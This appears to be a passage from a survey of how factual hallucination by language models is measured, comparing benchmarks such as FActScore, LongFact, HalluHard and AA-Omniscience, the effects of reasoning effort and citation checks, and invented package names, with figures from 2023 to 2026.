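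In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for the step at which errors enter a report. They studied three open-source systems in which some components summarise search results and another assembles the final text. They checked sentences from each component against the material it had received, and counted unsupported statements and missing or incomplete citations as errors.

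Combining sources seems much harder than summarising them one by one. Components that worked on a single document made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sentences, while the component of Nvidia's AI-Q that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62.0%. Model size cannot explain this pattern. In another system, MS-Agent, the small GPT-5 nano made mistakes in 0.9% of sentences when summarising one page at a time, while the larger GPT-5 mini made mistakes in 61.6% when writing chapters from many notes.

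In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in finished reports came from the component that assembled the text. About 31% of those errors were statements with no support in the material it received. In the rest, the statement matched the material but the citation was missing, incomplete or based on an uncited note. Citation mistakes at this step therefore made up roughly 58% of all errors in the reports. A failed citation check often reflects poor record-keeping rather than a false claim, so these failure rates do not measure how often claims are false.

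The study covers only 20 prompts, and its judge agreed with people on 76% of 50 sampled sentences. Its diagnosis did lead to a modest improvement. The share of claims supported by their citations rose by five percentage points when the assembling component was told to avoid uncited material and given original passages instead of notes.

None of these checks assesses the quality of the sources, so a model that accurately copies a mistake from a web page can pass every test described here. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no benchmark yet covers the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the cited passage, and the reliability of the source.

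### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and many have a setting for how much effort to spend on them. Fan and colleagues varied this setting on HalluHard's legal questions, without search:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Failed claims | Claims extracted | Different sources cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4% | 1,267 | 647 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8% | 1,449 | 798 |
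| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5% | 1,472 | 882 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7% | 1,477 | 920 |
| Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2% | 1,184 | 734 |
| Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7% | 1,389 | 895 |
| Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8% | 1,454 | 1,073 |

GPT-5.2 improved while Opus hardly changed, but almost all of GPT-5.2's gain came from switching reasoning on, and Opus has no result with reasoning off. The models differ less between low and high effort, where the failure rate fell by 3.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 1.4 for Opus. The rise at medium effort for GPT-5.2 may be noise, since claims from the same conversation tend to fail together.

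Switching reasoning on did not help every model or help in every subject. GPT-5.2 improved by 13 points on law and 4 on research questions, but got 1 point worse on medical guidelines. DeepSeek's reasoning model scored within 2 points of its ordinary one in all three areas.

Fan and colleagues suggest that extra effort brings no steady improvement because it leads to longer, more detailed answers, which have more room for errors. But longer answers raise the failure rate only if the added claims fail more often than the others, and for Opus they do not seem to have done so. Going from low to high effort added 270 extracted claims and about 104 failures, a rate of 39%, slightly below Opus's average. The high-effort answers therefore contained more wrong claims as well as more right ones. The benchmark takes at most five claims per answer, so these counts understate how much the answers grew.

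In programming, one invented function makes the whole answer fail, so longer answers could fail more often. This may be why reasoning appeared to hurt on Python. With reasoning, the failure rate rose from 28.7% to 34.7% for GPT-5, from 22.7% to 30.0% for GPT-5.2 and from 48.7% to 59.7% for DeepSeek. Any one of these increases could be chance, but the rate rose for all three models. On the other three languages, reasoning lowered the failure rate of both GPT models.

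*LLMPEDIA* provides the clearest evidence of harm in long answers. In its preliminary tests, Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5-mini write encyclopedia articles with minimal or low reasoning, under four kinds of instruction. In two, the model first wrote a fact sheet on the subject, and in two it had to state its confidence in each linked subject. Precision here excludes unverifiable claims.

| Instructions | Precision, minimal | Precision, low | Refuted, minimal | Refuted, low |
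|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 94.7% | 90.7% | 4.5% | 8.2% |
| Confidence | 94.5% | 92.1% | 4.5% | 7.0% |
| Fact sheet | 96.2% | 93.9% | 3.6% | 5.5% |
| Fact sheet and confidence | 96.3% | 95.3% | 3.4% | 4.3% |

Slightly more reasoning lowered precision in all four cases. Saeed and Razniewski say the extra reasoning added speculative detail. The higher refuted shares fit this. Wikipedia contradicted more of the claims, which missing evidence cannot explain. Longer articles alone cannot explain it either, because the judge checked at most ten claims per article. But each setting was a separate run, and the model chose subjects by following its own links, so the subjects may have differed.

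The fact sheets raised precision in every comparison, which suggests that extra writing before an answer is not always harmful. The instructions limited the sheets to facts in which the model had at least 75% confidence by its own estimate. How the model uses the extra text may therefore matter more than its length.

The kind of task may also help explain why reasoning lowered errors on legal questions and raised them in encyclopedia articles. Legal questions require working something out, such as whether a rule applies, while articles mostly require recall. *HalluWorld* (2026) found a similar split in short questions about a described situation. With extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.6's error rate fell from 3.7% to 1.7% on questions that it could answer by reading the description carefully, but rose from 20.1% to 25.2% on questions about what would happen next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the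 same pattern. The paper suggests that open-ended questions give a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate steps.

Reasoning can also introduce factual errors. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compared Qwen3 models with and without thinking on short factual questions. Thinking corrected some of the models' wrong answers but also changed some correct answers to wrong ones.

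Reasoning also has an inconsistent effect on how often models decline to answer. On Fan and colleagues' short questions, GPT-5.2 declined much more often with reasoning than without, especially about little-known works, but the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on things that do not exist, found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models than in others. Reasoning models were better at declining when the prompt asked whether the thing existed, but worse on other kinds of prompt. However, a larger reasoning budget did not raise the hallucination rate, and the open model GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at medium effort than at low. The length of the reasoning therefore cannot fully explain the difference between reasoning models and others.

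Training may partly explain why some reasoning models answer factual questions more accurately than others. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of 12 reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on two sets of short factual questions. Four had learned from worked examples before reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and all of them did better than their counterparts on both sets. The three trained by reinforcement learning alone did worse on at least one. These models also differed in their data and rewards, so the comparison cannot show whether the training method caused the difference.

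Yu and colleagues searched 58 sources for a case in which one change, with everything else held equal, made a model better at reasoning but less reliable on facts. They found none, which leaves open whether such a trade-off exists. Their standard is strict, and *LLMPEDIA*'s test would not meet it because it did not measure whether reasoning improved. For long answers, a direct test would keep the model and subjects the same, vary only the reasoning effort, and count the supported and refuted claims in each complete answer.

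## How the patterns changed from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, human annotators checking model-written biographies against Wikipedia rejected roughly half the claims. Two years later, OpenAI measured error rates of around 1% on prompts from the same benchmark. Models became more accurate in between, but the judge, the evidence and the counting rules also changed. Measured error rates then rose back above 50% on harder prompts.

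### The 2023 starting point

Min and colleagues reported a factual precision of 42.5% for InstructGPT and 58.3% for ChatGPT. Both models wrote about FActScore's 183 people without search, and annotators checked the claims against English Wikipedia. InstructGPT responded to 99.5% of the prompts and ChatGPT to only 85.8%, so part of ChatGPT's lead may come from declining the hardest names. But that can't explain the whole lead, because ChatGPT would still have averaged 50% if it had answered the remaining prompts and got every claim wrong.

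The automatic version of FActScore then rated 6,500 biographies by 13 more models. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored well above the open models of the time and well below human writers. In tests, the automatic score for a model differed from the score given by human annotators by less than two percentage points. That difference is small enough to rank models as far apart as these, but too large to rank models with error rates near 1%.

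### OpenAI's tests of GPT-5

The best-known later figures are in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model in August. OpenAI used prompts from FActScore and from both parts of LongFact, concepts and objects. The judge was o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. It listed the factual claims in each answer that were relevant to the prompt, then checked them on the web in batches of ten and marked each as true, false or unsure. The judge was also given the whole answer, so it could tell which film a claim about "the film" referred to.

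These are the shares of claims with errors:

| Prompts | o3, search | GPT-5-thinking, search | o3, no search | GPT-5-thinking, no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 4.5% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| LongFact, objects | 5.1% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 1.4% |
| FActScore biographies | 5.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 3.7% |

OpenAI's results without search cover seven models. The company states that GPT-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3 on every set of prompts, and the last two columns are the only pair that fits this statement.

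Comparisons within this table are fair because the prompts and the judge stay the same. Grading its own answers does not seem to have helped o3, which had the highest error rate of the five models on all three sets in OpenAI's results with search. But with search on, the model writing the answer and the judge may read the same web page and accept the same mistake.

The reason the error rate fell so far is less clear. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-5-thinking was right 55% of the time without search and o3 54%. If GPT-5-thinking had little more factual knowledge than o3, it probably made fewer errors in biographies by leaving out or qualifying details that o3 would have guessed. On SimpleQA, a model can avoid guessing only by declining to answer, and GPT-5-thinking declined only about 5% of the questions and got 40% wrong. GPT-5-thinking may instead have learned more about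 moderately well-known people, which SimpleQA would mostly miss because its questions are mainly about more obscure facts. Comparing the number of supported claims in the two models' biographies would help decide between these explanations.

### People are still the hardest subjects

Without search, all seven models in OpenAI's test made the most errors on biographies. Their error rates ranged from 0.8% to 5.9% on LongFact concepts and from 3.7% to 37.7% on biographies. Each model's biography rate was 3 to 16 times its concept rate without search, but only 1.3 to 2.3 times with search.

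Search removed 73% of GPT-5-thinking's errors in biographies but only 36% of its errors on concepts, as one would expect if the model remembers little about many of the people but can look them up. Missing evidence is a weaker explanation here than in the older studies. When GPT-5-thinking wrote its biographies with search, the same judge, searching the same web, found errors in only 1.0% of claims, so it cannot have been rejecting many true claims about these people. It might reject more true claims in biographies written without search, which may contain details that are harder to find online, but hardly enough to account for o3's 24.2% error rate.

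Biographies require more dates and names than explanations of concepts do, so they don't test the effect of rarity alone. But the result agrees with the tests that varied fame directly. For example, GPT-5's precision on rivers fell from 74% for the most viewed to 50% for the least viewed. Errors have become much less common on well-documented subjects but are still more common on obscure ones.

The concept prompts now barely separate models. Without search, five of the seven models had error rates between 0.8% and 1.1%. Those five must include at least two of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-nano, which got 44%, 24% and 11% of SimpleQA right. Since such models tie with GPT-5-thinking on the concept prompts, the test is close to saturated, meaning that scores are too near the limit to show further progress. On biographies, the same five models had error rates from 3.7% to 7.8%.

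SimpleQA has become saturated for models with search. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking scored 95.1% with search, and about 3% of the test's reference answers are probably wrong. A better model could therefore gain only about two percentage points.

### Why the scores do not form one curve

In 2023, ChatGPT had an error rate of 41.7% without search, while GPT-5-thinking had an error rate of 1.0% with search in 2025. GPT-5-thinking's 3.7% rate without search is a fairer comparison with ChatGPT's, although the two were still measured under different rules.

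The FActScore annotators counted irrelevant claims against a model, whereas OpenAI's judge listed only relevant claims. Leaving irrelevant claims out of the 2023 FActScore data would raise ChatGPT's precision from 58.3% to about 65% and InstructGPT's from 42.5% to about 50%.

The evidence also differs, because the 2023 annotators rejected anything that Wikipedia did not support, while o3 could accept a claim if any web page supported it. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues, who built the BAFE judge, had GPT-4o write about the same 183 people without search. With Wikipedia and Google as evidence, 5.5% of claims were unsupported in 100-word biographies and 9.5% in 500-word ones. The change of evidence alone is unlikely to explain why these rates are so much lower than ChatGPT's, so GPT-4o was probably much more accurate, though how much more is unknown.

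Even OpenAI's own figures for a single model are inconsistent. The company also tests its models on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations, where another judge with web access looks for major and minor errors. People agreed with this judge on 75% of claims, and after examining the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the judge tended to catch more real errors than people did. The GPT-5 system card gives the results mainly as percentage reductions. iThinkDifferent's *ChatGPT-5 shows fewer hallucinations but still makes mistakes* lists the rates per claim, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5 Is Here* has a second set of rates that match the card's reductions in answers with a major error. The December figures below are from AIgazine's summary of a later card, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

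| Test | Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| | o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| | GPT-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| | GPT-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5-thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| | GPT-5.1-thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| | GPT-5.2-thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5-thinking appears in both tests. Its error rate per claim fell by three quarters between August and December, but its share of answers with a major error rose by half. The model is unlikely to have become both better and worse at once, so the difference probably comes from the prompts, the judge or how the judge counted claims.

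In the December test, GPT-5.2's error rate per claim was 27% lower than GPT-5's. Comparing GPT-5.2's December rate with GPT-5's August rate would wrongly suggest a drop of 82%. On the other measure, the same comparison across tests would make GPT-5.2 look worse than GPT-5, although it did better in the December test. Progress was not steady, since GPT-5.1 did slightly worse than GPT-5 on both measures in that test.

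The two columns are easy to confuse. The Algorithmic Bridge describes the fall from o3's 22% to 4.8% as a 65% reduction, but those figures are the share of answers with a major error, which fell by 78%. The 65% is the reduction in wrong claims.

The August test also helps check how well the public prompts represent ordinary use. With search, GPT-5-thinking made errors in 4.5% of claims on the ChatGPT-style prompts and in 0.7% to 1.0% of claims on LongFact and FActScore. The ratio between these rates means little because the judges differed, but people evidently ask ChatGPT about more than encyclopedia subjects.

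### Harder prompts

The models that made few errors on LongFact did far worse on HalluHard, the benchmark by Fan and colleagues that requires citations. The table gives the full HalluHard ranking, without search unless stated. The last column averages the three areas scored by claim and leaves out programming, which is scored by whole answers.

| Model | Published average | Law, research and medicine only |
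|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 30.2% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 38.2% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 64.8% | 72.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6% | 75.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.5% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 75.8% | 78.5% |
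| GPT-5-mini | 75.9% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 76.8% | 77.5% |
| GLM-4.7-thinking | 77.1% | 83.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% | 85.2% |
| Kimi-K2-thinking | 80.1% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | 89.8% |

The top nine are in the same order in both columns, but Opus's lead among the models with search grows from 8 points to 15. Larger models did better within each family. GPT-5 beat its mini and nano versions, and Opus beat Sonnet, which beat Haiku.

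GPT-5-thinking appears in both this table and OpenAI's tests. Without search, it made errors in 1.1% to 3.7% of claims on LongFact and FActScore prompts, but its hallucination rate on HalluHard averaged 64.8%. According to Weights & Biases' *GPT-5 Benchmark Scores*, GPT-5 with thinking had a hallucination rate of 1.6% on HealthBench, a set of health conversations. Its rate on HalluHard's medical guidelines was 83.8%.

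Those pairs of figures measure different things. On LongFact, a claim passes if the judge finds it true. On HalluHard, the cited source must also exist and contain the claim. Suppose a model correctly writes that Ilona Berzsek, the invented chemist, died in 1974, but cites a history of Hungarian chemistry that never mentions her death. The claim would pass on LongFact but fail on HalluHard.

HalluHard's failure rates don't separate false claims from true claims that are badly sourced. Opus 4.5 with search failed on 29.6% of its claims on research questions. If nine in ten of those failed claims were true, about 3% of all its claims would be false, and if half were true, about 15% would be false.

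Fan and colleagues required citations because they define a hallucination as a claim with no basis in the model's training data or in the documents it was given, and outsiders can't search most models' training data. HalluLens, an earlier benchmark with a similar definition, worked around this problem by building its tasks from Wikipedia articles, which most models were presumably trained on. But a model may also have learned about a Wikipedia subject from other pages, so a conflict with Wikipedia doesn't prove that it invented the claim. Requiring a source gives the judge something definite to check. It still doesn't quite test the definition, because a model can learn a fact from its training data without learning where it came from, and may then cite the wrong source.

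The questions are also harder, and hard questions produce errors even when no citations are required. GPT-5-thinking, for example, got 40% of its SimpleQA answers wrong. Citations are difficult too. Human Progress reports a researcher's finding that GPT-5 without internet access fabricated or muddled 39% of its citations in literature reviews, half as many as GPT-4o. HalluHard combines hard questions with required citations, so its averages don't separate their effects.

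Models have improved on the harder prompts. GPT-5.2-thinking, released four months after GPT-5-thinking, had an average failure rate 11 points lower, with falls of 9 to 13 points in each of the four areas. This is a relative reduction of about a sixth, much smaller than the one between o3 and GPT-5-thinking on LongFact, though the two comparisons involve different models.

The misreported sources that dominate HalluHard were already a problem in 2023, when PerplexityAI's citations gave no indication of whether a sentence was accurate. FActScore and LongFact do not check citations. Unverifiable detail is also an old problem, but it now matters more to the score. For GPT-5-mini's LLMpedia articles, a benchmark could report an error rate of 1.2% or 31.7%, depending on whether it counted unverifiable claims as errors. This ambiguity was one problem among many when ChatGPT's error rate was above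 40%, but for the models of 2025 and 2026 it can account for more of the reported error rate than all other errors combined.

### Invented package names

One error that seems hardly to have declined in the best models is recommending software packages that do not exist. Programmers install ready-made code in packages, mostly from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. An attacker can register a package name that a model made up and fill the package with malicious code.

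Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated an earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues with the same prompts and five newer models. In the 2024 group, GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate of invented names, at 3.59% of all package mentions. Commercial models averaged 5.2% and open ones 21.7%. In 2026, the rates were:

| Model | Invented names, share of mentions | Answers with an invented name | Refused or gave no code | Invented names, leaving out refusals |
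|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.1% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.5% | 3.1% |

The last column covers only answers that contained code and gives the share with an invented name. GPT-5.4-mini has the worst rate per mention. It has the best rate per answer, but that is because it gave no code almost a third of the time.

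The best rate of 2026 is therefore the same as the best of 2024. The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, is no longer an outlier, but it is a single large model being compared with an average that included many smaller ones. Haiku also did better than the larger Sonnet. On HalluHard's programming questions, however, Haiku 4.5 failed far more often than Sonnet 4.5 (62.5% against 37.2%), so inventing a package and inventing a function may be different kinds of failure.

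The models tested were not the strongest of 2026, and Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini with minimal reasoning to save money. The models also had no access to the package registries, and a model that can look up a name before recommending it should rarely invent one. But GPT-4 Turbo had no registry access either, and after two years of development these newer models were no better at remembering which packages exist.

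Earlier versions of the study misjudged some package names, even though these should be the easiest claims to check, because a name is either in the registry or it isn't. They compared names with saved lists of packages, which were out of date by the time the models ran. They also counted some correct code as wrong. For example, a Python program imports the package scikit-learn as "sklearn", so a correct import name can be missing from a list of packages. After Churilov checked every name against the live registries in November 2026, all five models' hallucination rates fell by about a fifth. The number of names that all five models had invented fell from 127 to 104, and 26 of the earlier entries turned out to be correct import names.

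The 2024 figures did not get the same correction. If they were too high by as much, GPT-4 Turbo's rate would be about 2.9%, and the newer models would look slightly worse than the older one. The 2024 lists were probably less out of date when Spracklen and colleagues used them, so their figures might need a smaller correction.

Models from four companies invented the same 104 plausible package names, which shows that these errors are not random. Attackers do not seem to have exploited this much so far. About 1% of the invented names became real packages within six months, and the rate was no higher for names on a list that had accidentally become public. But at least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries had removed.

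### The newest models

For the models of 2026, much of the published evidence on factual errors comes from short questions or from prompts that only the developer has. AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* explains its scoring. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining earns nothing. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right. If *a* is the share of right answers and *h* the hallucination rate, then

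share of all questions answered wrongly = h(1 − a)

index = 100 × [a − h(1 − a)]

Gemini 3 Pro was right on 53% of the questions in late 2025 and had a hallucination rate of 88%. Claude Fable 5 scored 40 on the index in June 2026, with a hallucination rate of 55%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. The missing values for Fable 5 and for the older Claude 4.1 Opus follow from the formulas:

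| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 41% | 6% | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 61% | 21% | 17% | 55% |

Fable 5 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude 4.1 Opus, but it gave wrong answers to a third fewer questions because it answered more of them correctly and so had fewer chances to guess. The rate measures how a model behaves when it lacks the answer, so a user who wants to know how often the model will be wrong needs the "wrong" column. The Decoder attributes Fable 5's lead mainly to greater accuracy, which rises strongly with size among open models.

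Another Anthropic model from 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, was more willing to decline to answer. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its system card, reports that the model gave wrong answers to 12.1% of the questions in one multilingual test and was unsure about 55.2%. If it got the rest right, its hallucination rate by AA-Omniscience's formula would be 18%, though the two tests use different questions. In another test, the model rejected 80.0% of false premises, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Neither result shows whether the model would leave a doubtful date out of a biography, since the models in UNCLE rarely hedged on facts they did not know.

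OpenAI has moved to a different kind of test. The hallucinations section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses real ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, instead of LongFact or FActScore. The test measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the one the user flagged. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the improvement was largest at the fastest settings, which use the least reasoning.

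These prompts come from real use and are hard enough that models can still improve on them. OpenAI warns that error rates on them are much higher than in ordinary conversations. The way it chose them could also distort comparisons between models. Suppose an old and a new model each make an error in 10% of conversations, and half of those errors occur in the same conversations. On a set of only the conversations where the old model went wrong, the new model would go wrong half as often as the old one, although it is no more accurate overall. The effect on the comparison with Sol depends on how many of the flagged answers were Sol's. If they all came from older models, neither Sol nor Astra would be at this disadvantage.

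In the Harvey LAB-AA benchmark, a model prepares a piece of legal work from several documents. On the main measure, a material factual error such as an invented citation reduces the score for the whole submission to zero. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's result that GPT-6.2 Astra passed at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2, another model from late 2026. But a submission must also meet every other requirement of the assignment to pass, so Astra could have passed more often without inventing fewer citations.
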